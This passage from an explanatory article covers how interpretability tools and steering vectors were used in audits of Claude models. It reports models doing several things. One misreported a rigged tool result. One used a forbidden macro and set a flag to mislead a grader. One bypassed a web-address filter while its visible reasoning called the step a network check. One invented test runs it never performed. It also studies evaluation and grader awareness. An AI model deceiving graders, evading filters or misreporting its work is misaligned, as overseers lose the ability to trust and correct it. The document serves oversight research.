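The explanation was useful here without anyone turning it into a vector, because it pointed to training examples that developers could correct or remove. Doing so should reduce the switching in every language. Steering the model away from Russian would have dealt with one symptom, and might have made the model worse at answering people who wanted Russian. Retraining without the faulty examples would show whether they were the whole cause.

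An activation oracle would probably have been less useful here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to think of a question they could have asked it, and if they had asked whether the model thought the user was Russian, it might have just guessed yes.

In another case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated that the answer to a problem was 24 but then wrote 48. The researchers suspected that it had memorized problems with wrong answers, and again used an NLA to help trace the behaviour to the training data.

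### Checking a text explanation with features

In the Opus 4.6 audit, researchers also used features to check an NLA's explanation. They had the model solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then gone back to that answer. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

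They then drew an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's output. Both affected the final answer, but the features from the earlier calculation had more influence. This supports the NLA's account of where 491 came from. It doesn't settle whether the model intended to deceive, because a model could favour its own calculation either way.

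The graph only estimates these effects. An intervention like the one in the Texas experiment would be a stronger test. Researchers could suppress the features for numbers ending in 91 and see whether the model then reports 492.

### Steering a model's suspicion that it is in a test

Safety tests are informative only if models behave in them as they would in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation described the scenario as constructed to manipulate the model.

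Because nobody can directly check whether a model suspects it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made suspicion more or less likely and looked for a matching change in the NLA's explanations. They ran the NLA at 50 random tokens in the model's responses and counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed test awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the rate was 16%, although the model never mentioned a test.

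These figures are better for comparing situations than for estimating how often the model is suspicious. If the 50 explanations were independent, a 0.6% chance of each one mentioning testing would be enough to flag 26% of transcripts. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate of awareness than the model's own open statements did, and even explanations at tokens next to those statements did not mention a test.

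The researchers then made steering vectors from the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and on a matched prompt. They added the vectors at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average length of an activation in the middle layer. On all six evaluations, steering towards testing raised the NLA measure and steering away lowered it, including on evaluations where the model never mentioned being tested.

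This result doesn't show that an NLA can detect a suspicion that arises without steering, because the steering changed the activations that the NLA was reading. If the vector represents the idea of a test, an NLA should be able to identify it, just as NLAs can identify many other steering vectors. The comparison between evaluations and ordinary use is better evidence on that point, as is an experiment in which the researchers rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. The NLA measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

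### Reading and acting in later audits

Anthropic has kept using NLAs mainly for reading and contrastive vectors for acting. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro despite instructions not to, and set a flag in its code indicating that it had used none. The NLA's explanations described the flag as a way to mislead a grader. To change the model's behavior, researchers used vectors built from stories about characters with particular emotions. *White-Box Interpretability*, by hugobowne, reports that vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative emotions reduced them, which few people would have predicted from the labels.

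Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, describes a way to limit how many transcripts need close investigation. Probes that take little compute checked every transcript during most of the model's later training, and an agent with an NLA investigated transcripts that the probes or other sources had flagged. In one transcript, the model got around a filter on web addresses by splitting an address into pieces. Its visible reasoning described this as a network check, while the NLA's explanation described a trick to bypass the filter. Developers sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but they never trained the model directly on the probe scores.

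Researchers studied whether an earlier version of the same model was thinking about how a grader would judge its work. The NLA's explanations showed signs of this mostly in coding environments that Anthropic had classed as easier to exploit. Probes made from contrasting prompts gave broadly similar results. The researchers could not measure it with SAEs, and Anthropic suggests that either the SAEs lacked the right features or the procedure for interpreting them was inadequate. As in the auditing game, a complex idea was easier to find in the NLA's text than among SAE features.

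The researchers tested whether this awareness affected behaviour by making steering vectors from pairs of short prompts. In one pair, for example, the first prompt was about an assistant writing code and the second was about an assistant whose code would be graded. Steering away from grading made the model less likely to flag small decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct, or declare that it had followed instructions. The model also earned less reward for its behaviour. Steering mostly changed how the model presented its work rather than how it solved the tasks.

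The NLA helped identify grader awareness as a concept to test, but the researchers wrote the contrasting prompts themselves. The experiment therefore supports the claim that grader awareness affects behaviour, but it doesn't test any particular explanation or the NLA's ability to produce a vector. Awareness is unlikely to be the only cause, because when researchers made the training prompts look more like ordinary use, the same habits became less common but the NLA measure of awareness fell only modestly.

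Steering against awareness of being tested gave a more ambiguous result. Researchers tried three vectors on 200 scenarios, at a tenth of the strength used in the main experiment on Opus 4.6. Only one, built from descriptions of agents that behave differently when observed, clearly reduced the model's mentions of tests and increased its misaligned behaviour. But control vectors built from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving, sometimes changed misaligned behaviour by a similar amount. Part of the increase could therefore come from disturbing the model, whatever the vector represents.

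The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's report of a similar modest increase in that model and a second possible explanation for it. The model may recognise attempts at misuse partly by suspecting a test. If so, removing the suspicion would make it more compliant, but this wouldn't show that it behaves worse in ordinary use, where the same suspicion might arise.

The Mythos 5 audit also compared three measures of evaluation awareness: the NLA, probes, and a follow-up question about how likely it was that the conversation was a test. The measures agreed only weakly. The probes gave similar results for ordinary use and for scenarios based on real coding sessions, but the NLA did not, so whether a test seems realistic can depend on which measure is used. Anthropic suggests that the measures may capture different kinds of awareness, or that some may be flawed.

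In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again described an investigating agent with an NLA, this time without a follow-up steering experiment. In one transcript, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and claimed that one strategy had won decisively in its test runs. The transcript alone showed that this claim was false, because the model had no way to run code. The NLA's explanations also described the model as inventing the experiment. This matters for deciding whether the model made a mistake or knowingly misled the user, but nobody can verify it by rereading the transcript.

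Anthropic also planned to use steering in a released product. Willison (2026) quotes the first version of the June card, which listed steering vectors among the methods that might make Fable 5 less effective at helping develop competing AI models. Users would not have been told. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction, and such requests now go visibly to a less capable model. The reversal concerned secrecy and is not evidence of how well the steering would have worked.
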